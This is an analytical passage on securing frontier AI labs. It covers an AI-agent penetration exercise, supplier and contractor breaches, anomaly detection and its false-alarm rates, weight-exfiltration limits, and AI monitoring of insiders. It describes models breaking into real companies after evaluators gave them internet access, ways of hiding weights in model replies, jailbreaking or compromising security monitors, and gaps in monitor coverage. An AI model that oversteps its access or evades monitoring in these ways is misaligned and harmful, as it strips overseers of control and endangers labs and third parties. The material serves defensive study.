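The exercise is still a single case. AISI does not know how many paths its models missed, and its platform is not a system where a laboratory stores its model weights. An attacker with a researcher's account could also have found this path for £150, so the advantage goes to whichever side searches first. Searching is easier for the defender, who can use a copy of the system and does not have to hide. A basic commercial alerting product flagged nothing the autonomous agent did, but a more advanced monitoring system detected the agent's repeated attempts to take on other credentials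 and some unexpected traffic. An attacker might therefore have been caught before completing the chain.

### When laboratories probe their own systems

OpenAI already searches its own systems this way, as Brockman describes. But AISI's study is a better guide to what such searches achieve because it gives the starting point, the cost and the reports that proved wrong.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security goals, describes an automated system that attacked the filters meant to stop the company's models helping with biological weapons. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. On 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human bounty entry 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. This is good evidence that AI can search persistently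 for ways around a filter, but the test did not involve Anthropic's networks, cloud accounts or weight storage.

A probe also helps only if someone runs it on the right system. In March 2026, a draft blog post revealed Mythos Preview before Anthropic had announced it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a misconfigured content management system, the software used to prepare and publish web pages. One wrong setting in such a system can make unpublished pages public even if the source code has no flaws. A simple automated check that tried to open drafts without logging in might have caught the mistake. The leak happened even though Anthropic already had a model that it considered exceptionally good at finding weaknesses.

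### Outside services

A laboratory can test its own cloud accounts as hard as it likes, but it needs permission to attack a supplier's systems. Outsiders it asks to test its defences face similar limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which sets general rules for people who report flaws, excludes systems run by service providers and contractors, even those under an Anthropic web address.

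Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, showed in October 2026 how flaws in other companies' business software can expose a laboratory. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through such flaws, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The Washington Post obtained a draft of Cathedral's report, and Anthropic confirmed part of it. Cathedral said the material it reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Inc. Russia adds that some of the messages discussed advanced models.

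Anthropic acknowledged that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. BigBang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm Cathedral's list of what its agents had found. Each side has an interest in its version, because Cathedral sells security services to the government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

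Anthropic said Cathedral's researchers spent several days on its own software before turning to outside tools, according to UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. This is some evidence that Anthropic's own software was the harder target, and it shows attackers changing routes when the first one fails. But TechRadar reports that people made the early attempts and AI agents made the later ones. Since Cathedral changed both its method and its target, it is unclear how much of its success was due to weaker software.

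Security researchers quoted in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* saw a lapse in basic precautions around outside software, not a sophisticated AI attack. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and told the Post that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day and kept the affected services off until their vendors confirmed repairs.

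Chat messages are much less sensitive than model weights, but they may contain the methods behind a model. RAND's separate report on protecting those methods lists 44 attack vectors. Mowshowitz called the Slack access the scariest hack of its week and noted that OpenAI also does much of its work on Slack. A flaw in one popular service could therefore expose several laboratories, however well each audits its own code.

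OpenAI had a similar problem with its discussion forum. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. From there they retrieved information about where OpenAI stores and manages its source code, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. They reported the initial flaw to OpenAI and to Discourse, which makes forum software. OpenAI then reduced the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens. OpenAI may not have been able to repair the flaw in the forum software alone, but it could correct the excessive permissions. A model could look for such permissions by listing every connected service and testing what its tokens give access to.

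Attackers can also reach a company through its suppliers' suppliers. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes how a criminal group first took billing details and secrets, the digital keys that let programs log in to one another. Later that month, intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and used it to reach those machines and then customers' data, including datasets. The software company Notion, which used Fireworks, warned that some of its own customers were affected. An audit of Notion's code could not have revealed the danger to those customers, because the break-in began with Notion's supplier.

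Vendors can use AI to audit their own closed products. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bug bounties, joined Project Glasswing in July to use Mythos 5 on its own infrastructure and products (Salivio, 2026, *HackerOne joins Anthropic cyber defence AI programme*). Without a vendor's cooperation, a laboratory can still examine a compiled program, as in the Windows study, if it has a copy and the licence allows this. It cannot do so for an online service whose code never leaves the vendor's servers, so it can only limit what the service stores and what it can access.

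### Contractors and evaluators

Laboratories also give outsiders direct access to their models. Anthropic hires vendors whose workers rate and test its models through "human feedback platforms". In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to discover that a few of these workers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the workers used several models outside their assigned tasks, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of weights or customer data.

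Code auditing might have caught the flaw that exposed the key. But Anthropic's February risk report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, so an audit based on that report could have skipped them. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the roughly 50,000 people who could use the platforms without the usual biological-weapons filters. Anthropic now thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Auditing the platforms' code would not have shown how carefully the vendors checked their recruits.

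SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a second account of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that April. A group from an online forum reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located the model by combining these with details from a breach at Mercor, a recruitment and training company. The two accounts may describe the same incident, although one mentions data-labelling vendors and the other an evaluator. In either case, outsiders reached a restricted model through a contractor without stealing its weights.

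Evaluators can create openings by mistake as well. The security company Irregular, which Anthropic had hired to test its models, gave the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that models broke into real companies on three occasions, and that neither Anthropic nor the companies noticed at the time. Here the harm was to outside companies, but the same kind of connection could let an intruder into the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* calls the incidents a failure of operational security and describes new practices for outside evaluators. A model could automatically check whether a test environment has an internet connection, but only if the laboratory is allowed to inspect the contractor's machines.

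### Staff and stolen credentials

A code auditor can find passwords left in source code, and other AI tools can search documents, chat messages and public leaks for exposed keys. The laboratory can then cancel these passwords and keys, but it may learn too late about a key taken directly from an employee's laptop.

Criminals already hijack companies' accounts with model providers and sell the use of them, which Google's security teams call "LLMjacking". Greig reports that the teams saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that the criminals mainly looked for tokens and credentials. These thieves wanted computing time, but the same credentials might give a more ambitious group its first foothold.

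Deception is harder to find in advance because the weakness is in a person's judgement. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* argues that Mythos Preview can find bugs but cannot account for social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access. Other AI tools could screen messages for signs of fraud or send staff practice scams, but they would help less with a phone call to an employee's private number.

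Coercion leaves even less to detect, because an employee under threat, like one who has chosen to steal, can log in from the usual laptop at the usual time. RAND therefore recommends more than training for staff. At SL4, it recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company. RAND also recommends requiring several people to approve sensitive access to weights, so that an attacker has to deceive or coerce more than one person.

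### Hardware and buildings

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An intruder who controls the machine a program runs on can read the weights from its memory even while the program runs correctly. RAND's demands on suppliers begin at SL3, where a laboratory should monitor and secure the whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

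Firmware, the software built into a device, is the part of the device that AI can examine most easily. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for source-code auditing of all hardware used on devices. A model could do some of this work if the manufacturer supplied the code, and might analyse the compiled version if it did not. But an audit of the intended design cannot prove that the delivered chip matches it. Someone may have altered the chip in the factory or replaced the device in transit. Detecting this takes trusted manufacturers, physical inspection and tests of the hardware.

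Physical access to a data centre bypasses many digital defences. A person beside the machines can remove a disk, attach a device or change a cable. AI can analyse camera footage and compare entry records with work schedules, which might reveal a technician in the wrong room, but it cannot lock a door or search a bag. RAND recommends guards, complete access logs and tests in which hired experts try to get into the building.

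Laboratories also need to protect their offices, because a recorder in a meeting room could capture their methods without access to their computers. BigBang News reports an FBI investigation in October 2026 of an engineer accused of recording internal OpenAI meetings with a hidden device. The accusation is unproven.

Computers also leak information through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, the power it uses or the radio waves it gives off. Source code does not fully determine these effects, which also depend on the chip and its surroundings. A model can look for code whose running time depends on secret data, and it might help engineers search their measurements for patterns, but someone still has to measure the actual machine. RAND calls for shielding against the simplest electromagnetic eavesdropping at SL4. At SL5 it adds random noise, deliberate delays and responses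 that always take the same time.

Anthropic had no public goals for some of these risks until 19 October 2026, when it added data-centre physical security and platform security to its roadmap. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" machines, which it runs without a cloud provider's software layer. The target date for this broad set of improvements is 1 July 2027. Anthropic may already have had protections of this kind without publishing a goal for them. But in the same update it acknowledged that its prototype of a highly secure research environment had not focused on matching physical controls. Anthropic is becoming responsible for more of its hardware, and AI cannot do most of the work of protecting it.

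The table lists the routes that code auditing wholly or partly misses. Each entry in the middle column is a judgement, and AISI's exercise provides direct evidence only for settings and permissions.

| Attack vector | AI's reach | Remaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Staff deceived or coerced | Low: can screen messages and run practice scams | Approval by several people; fewer people with access |
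| Stolen credentials | Medium: can find exposed keys and unusual logins | Hardware security keys; short login periods |
| Excessive permissions and wrong settings | High: can probe the live system and chain weaknesses | Least privilege; engineers who judge and fix the findings |
| Outside services | Medium: can test the laboratory's connections, but needs the vendor's consent to go further | Less data in each service; narrow permissions |
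| Contractors and evaluators | Low to medium: can check accounts and test environments | Vetting; separate accounts; contracts that allow inspection |
| Closed vendor products | Medium: can analyse compiled programs; the vendor can audit the source | Isolation of the product; a choice of vendors |
| Chips and firmware | Low to medium: can audit firmware, but not confirm that a chip matches its design | Trusted manufacturers; hardware inspection |
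| Data-centre access | Low: can review footage and entry records | Guards, locks and searches |
| Signals leaking from hardware | Low: can find some timing leaks and help analyse measurements | Shielding, added noise and constant response times |

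## Can anomaly detection catch an intruder stealing weights?

An intruder who gets in through a deceived employee, a supplier or a carelessly granted permission still has to find the weights, read them and send them out. Each step leaves entries in the laboratory's logs, and anomaly detection has to pick these out from the millions that ordinary work produces. Its chance of success depends heavily on how many false alarms it raises and how long the theft takes.

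### How a detector learns normal behaviour

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways to detect intruders. Signature detection looks for behaviour that matches known attacks, so it tends to miss new methods. Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, so it can catch new attacks and people who abuse legitimate access, but it also flags unusual behaviour that is harmless.

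The detector first needs a few weeks of logs. Login records show the account, device, place and time. File-read records show the program, the file and the amount of data read, and network flow records show which two machines communicated and how much data they exchanged. The detector uses these logs to build a profile of each account and machine, which includes measures such as how many gigabytes an account reads in a day.

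An anomaly detector scores new activity by its distance from a profile of normal activity. Suppose a researcher's account reads 20 GB a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 5 GB. A day with 60 GB is eight standard deviations above the average and would score very high. Other detectors learn the usual order of log entries and give a high score to an entry that rarely follows the ones before it. Any score above a chosen threshold raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also raises more false alarms.

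Combining several signs is hard because they may not be independent. If one login in 100 comes from a new device and one in 50 comes at an odd hour, independent signs would coincide once in 5,000 logins. But an employee who flies to a conference with a new laptop will trigger both at once. Axelsson also warns that an attacker may train the system to treat his activities as ordinary, for instance by reading slightly more data each week.

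### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Axelsson's main argument is that intrusions are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Let *i* be the share of events that belong to an intrusion, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

*i* × *d* / (*i* × *d* + (1 − *i*) × *f*).

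He imagines a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so *i* is 0.002 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. To make two-thirds of them real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001 per cent. At that rate, 58 per cent of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70 per cent of intrusions. Whether staff can trust an alarm therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

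Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate a system whose alarms were false half the time, but cited studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators would stop believing the alarms at that rate.

Suppose a laboratory logs 10 million events a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them. Staff would face about 10,000 false alarms a day. If AI triage removed 99 per cent of these, about 100 would remain, which a small team could read.

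Triage also discards some real signs of intrusion. If the detector and triage each keep 90 per cent of the real signs they receive, 81 per cent reach a person. If an intrusion leaves two independent signs, the chance that at least one reaches a person is 96 per cent.

The team must also stay alert when nothing is happening. If a serious intrusion happens once a year and leaves ten events in the logs that point to it, about eight would reach the staff, along with some 36,500 false alarms, so about one alert in 4,500 would be real.

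The measured share of alerts that are false varies widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents for triage, cites research in which almost 99 per cent of alerts were false and industry reports that put the figure at 40 to 45 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Axelsson's false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. They also depend on what an organisation counts as false, since an alert can correctly report a strange login that turns out to be harmless.

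### What a language model adds

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine-learning detectors did well in research but were seldom used in real networks. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen, while an intrusion detector has to recognise attacks it has not seen before. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities are common, and a detector reports only that something is unusual, so a person has to work out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson advised designers to target a narrow, well-understood threat instead of trying to detect every kind of intrusion.

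A language model helps most with working out what an alert means. If the detector flags the 60 GB day, the model can search the logs for what else the account did, read the script that opened the files, and check whether the researcher's team had announced a large job. It then closes the alert or escalates it to a person, giving its reasons.

Anthropic's detection team described a system of this kind, CLUE, in May 2026. It searches Slack messages, internal documents, code and company data before any analyst sees the alert, then gives a verdict and a confidence score. When an analyst asks it to investigate, it makes 25 tool calls on average and finishes in three to four minutes, which the team says used to take hours. CLUE also examines weak signals that analysts previously had no time for, which could let a laboratory lower its detector's threshold without overwhelming its staff.

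The internal documents are a benefit of privileged access. An outside security company could use the same model, but it would not know that a team had planned to move 60 GB that night.

### Tests on security logs

The published tests show that triage can remove nearly all false alarms and still miss many attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded company logs that included a multi-stage attack. It gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and let the agents search the logs for evidence. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

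The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work. The best missed 40 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70 per cent. If the detector in the earlier example fed its alerts to the best of these agents, the two together would catch only about 54 per cent of the real signs, instead of 81.

Many of the misses occurred because agents tended to treat empty search results as evidence that the activity was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. In four of the five methods, agents whose searches all came back empty dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. Asking agents to check their own decisions led to more errors. One form of self-review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

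Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges between them. The system needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. It missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. Its published scores imply that it escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, which means it removed almost 99 per cent of the false alarms. Overall, it did slightly better than the triage in the example.

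This result probably overstates how well the system works. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule fired on anything harmless in this sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The attacker was mostly scanning a website, which sets off many alerts, and only two alerts concerned an attempt to gain wider permissions. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts.

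The test suggests that the system's design matters more than the strength of its model. With the same three-part design, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, scored almost as well as GPT-4.1. If that holds for quieter attacks, early access to frontier models helps a laboratory less in triage than in finding flaws, and other companies could protect themselves about as well as the laboratories can.

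Newer models did better in a smaller test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 alerts, half of them real, and it judged 96 correctly. GPT-5 scored 97 per cent on another set of 35 alerts, but only five of these were attacks, and its single mistake was to miss one of them. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 86 per cent. Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare, and five attacks are too few to estimate a miss rate.

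The same study tested whether models could reconstruct whole incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82 per cent of the questions correctly, but got every answer right in only eight of 25 incidents. A laboratory could use such a model to notice a theft, but would need people to work out everything the intruder had touched.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's models already triage almost all of its initial alerts, but Brockman advises other companies to start more cautiously, by having a model review alerts that staff have already resolved. Later the model can handle live alerts, and eventually close narrowly defined false positives by itself. Reviewing old alerts is an easy way to check whether the model agrees with the staff. But if the staff missed an intrusion, a model that also misses it will appear correct.

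Anthropic says that CLUE cut false positives from about one in three alerts to 7 per cent. That means analysts waste less time, but CLUE could have reached that figure while missing almost any number of attacks. Suppose there were originally 1,000 alerts, of which 333 were false. The triage could have reached 7 per cent by removing about 283 false alerts and keeping all 667 real ones, or by wrongly discarding half of the real ones and removing more of the false ones.

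Neither company gives a miss rate for its alert triage. Anthropic's team says accuracy is harder to measure than speed. It reviews CLUE's verdicts and records disagreements, but is still working out how often CLUE catches something analysts would miss, and how often it misses something they would catch.

Anthropic has published part of such a measurement for a related system, which monitors its coding agents for harmful actions. According to Anthropic's February risk report, a model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model filtered out common false positives, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests with invented examples of subtle sabotage, the first model caught 91 per cent. Anthropic had not tested the filter, so the share of real cases that would have reached the researcher was unknown.

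A laboratory could estimate its miss rate by staging thefts. Its security team would copy a harmless file of the same size as the weights, using methods unknown to the people on watch, and count how many attempts reached them as alerts. The team would need dozens of attempts to get a useful estimate, which would cover only the methods it thought to try.

### Why weights are easier to watch than most secrets

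Weights are easier to define than most of a laboratory's other secrets, so they suit the narrow approach that Sommer and Paxson recommended. The laboratory knows exactly which files it wants to protect, how large they are, where they should be, and which programs need to read them.

Monitoring only complete reads of weight files can almost remove the base-rate problem. Suppose that 200 of the 10 million daily events are such reads. A rule that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them raises two false alarms a day, and a person can investigate both thoroughly. The rule's false-positive rate is ten times that of the general detector, but it examines only one event in 50,000. It could be a simple list of approved programs and destinations, with no machine learning.

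The rule works only if the intruder cannot imitate an approved program or switch off the log. The program that serves the model to customers has a legitimate reason to read the whole file, so if an intruder controlled that program, the laboratory would have to notice the data leaving.

### How an egress limit buys time

The time it takes to send a file is its size divided by the connection speed. Developers have published models with about a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes.

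| Speed of outgoing data | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| 0.1 MB/s | 116 days |

At 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed for a data-centre connection, the theft takes 13 minutes, which is too short for most security teams to respond. Suppose an alert waits an hour before someone reads it, and confirming the theft and cutting the connection takes two more. At 10 Gbit/s, the thief would have finished long before then. If the connection were limited to 1 MB/s, only about 1 per cent of the weights would have left, and that fragment would not run as a model.

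A limit also makes a weak detector more useful by giving it more chances. If monitoring has a 20 per cent chance each day of exposing the transfer, and the days are independent, a thief who needs 11.6 days escapes notice with probability

0.8^11.6 ≈ 0.075.

The laboratory would catch the theft in time in about 92 per cent of cases. A thief who halved the copying speed would take twice as long, and the chance of success would fall to 0.6 per cent. These figures overstate the laboratory's chances if a disguise that works one day works every day. A thief may also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would halve the time but make the model slightly worse. But Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte", and weights that large would take longer to steal.

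Anthropic puts a cap on outbound bandwidth first in its February list of security controls for weights, but does not give the limit. Related controls stop people from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and reject requests for sensitive resources from unapproved networks even if the credentials are valid. None of these controls depends on a model's judgement, so the bandwidth cap may do more to stop a theft than a better detector would. A detector still has to notice the theft before all the weights have been copied out.

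The limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, each server would send 100 MB, which takes under two minutes at 1 MB/s. No single server would look very unusual, so a limit on each machine would barely slow the theft.

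### Routes that the limit does not cover

Someone inside the data centre could steal the weights without using the outgoing network, either by copying them to a pocket-sized drive, which can hold several terabytes, or by removing a disk that already holds them. The file-read log may record the copying but would not record the removal of the disk.

Legitimate copies elsewhere create a similar gap. A laboratory may keep its weights with several cloud providers and on research machines, and the limit protects only the networks where it is installed. Laboratories also approve large, fast transfers to move new models between data centres. An intruder who can change the destination of one of these transfers may get a full copy at full speed, and a detector trained on such transfers may give it a low anomaly score.

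The model's replies are the hardest route to close, because a laboratory has to send them to customers. An intruder who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. Rinberg and colleagues tested a way of checking replies against what the model should have produced. They estimate that it would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200.

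A delay of that length could remove much of the reason for the theft. AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in four to seven months, so a thief who waited 200 days might receive a model no better than one available for free. The delay depends on the laboratory checking the replies on a machine the intruder does not control.

The check is harder to use as an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that Rinberg and colleagues' method raised an alarm on almost every stream of harmless traffic if a single suspicious word or word fragment was enough to trigger it. This is the base-rate problem again, since a long stream of text contains many chances for a false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the evidence over time, so the failure is partly due to how the later study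 applied their method.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combined weak evidence across many replies. Their method caught every simulated leak by an attacker with limited knowledge of the server, typically within 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. It did not detect some slower leaks by a better-informed attacker within the 250 replies of each test. Those leaks carried a few hundredths of a bit per token, so stealing 1 TB would take hundreds of trillions of tokens. But an intruder could leak a password or an access key at that rate, then use it to try a faster way to steal the weights.

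## Can AI monitoring stop insiders?

Every way around an egress limit requires access to servers, disks or transfer settings, which some of a laboratory's staff already have. An employee doesn't have to break in, so the logs show nothing unusual during the early stages of a theft, when a detector might catch an outsider. Research work also changes constantly. An engineer who joins a new project opens unfamiliar files, asks for new permissions and runs large jobs at night, and an engineer who is preparing to steal might do the same.

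Monitoring insiders also helps against outsiders, because most outsiders first have to impersonate an insider, as Shlegeris (2024) points out in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. An impostor is usually easier to spot than a real employee, who knows what normal work looks like in the job and may also know what the security team watches.

### The theft at Google

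The U.S. Department of Justice says Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres, a job that gave him access to confidential material about their hardware and software. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account, about three a day on average, according to the department's 2025 indictment. Prosecutors said he copied text from internal documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network, raised no alarm, according to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*.

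Google's security staff learned from a tip on 29 December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. They then read the activity logs from his laptop and found the uploads, according to The Wire China. By then 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's office badge on three days in December when he was in China.

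A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stand, and in September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

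The case is good evidence that a company can record a theft without noticing it. A model reading the logs in 2022 might have flagged an engineer who kept sending new PDFs to a personal account. But that pattern is easier to spot in hindsight, since many employees upload harmless files to their own accounts. Ding's lawyers argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of Google staff and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the defence, but if the lawyers were right about access, Ding's reading of these documents would not have stood out. The clearest warning sign, his presentation in Beijing, took place outside Google's systems.

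An egress limit would have done little to stop Ding. If they averaged 1 MB each, 1,000 files would take about 17 minutes to transfer under a limit of 1 MB/s. A laboratory therefore depends more on monitoring to protect its methods than to protect its weights.

### Shlegeris's four strategies

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. His essay applies some of the same techniques to people. He argues that powerful AI would make it practical to adopt security policies that now take too much human work or would require the company to trust the people doing the checking. He assumes that the AI is not itself trying to undermine the company.

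His first strategy is to monitor every action. Whenever an employee types a command, an AI examines it in context before the computer runs it. The AI blocks a very suspicious command and alerts a colleague, and it marks a mildly suspicious one for review without telling the employee. Companies can already require a second person to approve an action, but they can't afford to do this for every action.

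AI monitoring only works if every action passes through the monitor. One commenter on the essay, who has worked on access management, warned that good logs take a huge investment. For example, many organisations don't record the internet addresses their machines look up, because there are so many. An insider who knows that the company monitors one program can also use a different one.

Administrators are especially hard to monitor. Their ordinary work includes changing permissions, copying disks and restarting services, all of which a thief might do too. Some can also switch off the monitor. To watch them, a laboratory would have to send its logs to machines that other people run and that the administrators cannot change.

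An expert might still write a harmful command that looks innocent to the monitor. Shlegeris therefore proposes "trust displacement", in which people can no longer run such commands themselves. Instead, an employee describes the task in plain English, and an AI system administrator carries it out. The AI must be competent enough to do the work and hard to talk into doing harm. The commenter thought this could be particularly powerful. Some companies already limit staff to a set of approved actions, but designing the set is laborious, so they do it only for the most sensitive work.

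Trust displacement reduces the risk from administrators more than the other strategies do, because it transfers their powers to an AI instead of monitoring how they use them. But someone has to configure the AI and repair it when it fails, and that person can probably do whatever the AI can. The laboratory therefore has to trust fewer people, each of whom could do more damage.

AI could also write much narrower permissions for each person and program. SELinux, a set of security tools for Linux, already supports such permissions, but Shlegeris says almost nobody outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to configure. Someone might have to write 100 lines of permissions for one script, run the script, find out which necessary actions the rules had blocked, and try again, but a model could do this quickly.

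This assumes that the laboratory knows what access each job needs. The commenter replied that good permission management also means finding ways for people to work with less access, and that people dislike changing their habits. Staff at a laboratory in a hurry may threaten to join a competitor rather than change theirs. Narrower permissions might have kept some documents from Ding, but not the ones he needed for his job. They also do little to stop an administrator who can grant new permissions, unless someone else has to approve them.

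The last strategy is to have AI investigate the suspicious activity that simpler detectors flag, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already do when they triage alerts. At Google, people investigated after a strong tip. With cheap AI investigators, a company could follow up much weaker signs. This strategy still needs an initial alert and accurate logs, and an administrator who can edit the logs can remove evidence or make a colleague look guilty.

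### How many attempts does an insider get?

Shlegeris is "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce security risk overall, but he is more confident about insiders. He thinks an AI that understood the laboratory's networks and work should make it possible to drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data.

He considers jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its rules) a crucial problem, but suggests that a monitor may not need to resist all of them. For example, a model that investigates odd network connections doesn't have to read any text the suspect wrote. An insider may also get few chances to find a working jailbreak, because the laboratory can dismiss anyone it catches trying.

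Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *c* the chance that it fails and the laboratory catches the insider. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the insider tries again. The chance of eventual success is then

*s* / (*s* + *c*).

If *s* is 1 per cent and *c* is 50 per cent, the insider eventually succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. Even if *c* is only 5 per cent, the insider succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. With no chance of being caught, a patient insider would almost certainly succeed.

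The argument is weaker against an outsider using an employee's account, because the outsider can switch to another account when the laboratory closes the first. A state can likewise recruit a second employee. The argument is also weak if the first attempt is likely to work. Ding's uploads, for example, got through for almost a year.

Another commenter thought in 2024 that models were nowhere near good enough for any of this, and would break things even when nobody was trying to fool them. That objection is out of date for alert triage, but it may still be fair for giving an AI an administrator's powers.

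The most serious reply was that the more power a laboratory gives its security AI, the more an attacker gains by taking control of it. An insider is most likely to know which message would fool it. A compromised monitor could then destroy evidence, or fabricate it against an employee who had noticed the theft. The commenter also argued that a laboratory can test whether a new model is more capable than the last, but cannot so easily test a security system that its AIs have designed. The designers and the testers may share a blind spot that an attacker finds first. Shlegeris called the essay a plausible hypothesis and did not claim that its case for easy SL5 security was airtight.

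### What Anthropic's monitoring covers

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is the closest public plan to Shlegeris's proposal. Its target date is 1 January 2027, and Anthropic kept it in the October revision of its roadmap. The company wants to detect theft and sabotage of its models, and manipulation of their training by insiders, attackers or the models themselves. Putting the records in one place should help, because a theft can leave traces in several systems, and each trace can look harmless by itself. Ding's badge scans, for instance, were suspicious only to someone who knew where he was or watched the footage.

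The main monitoring system in Anthropic's August report is narrower because it reads only what models do for the company's staff. It would miss an employee who copies a file by hand, although Anthropic's separate anomaly detection might detect this. Coverage also varies. One monitor reads all the reasoning and replies from the most common set-ups for running agents. A second also reads the instructions, but covers only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. That share falls to 0.2 per cent for other internal traffic in which models use tools, according to the security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If the sample is random, the second monitor has an 82 per cent chance of reading none of 100 such actions, although the first may flag some of them.

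The filter that screens the monitors' alerts cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the report. If the monitors catch 91 per cent of sabotage, as in Anthropic's February tests, and the filter discards half of that, only about 46 per cent reaches the staff, who review about 50 cases a week.

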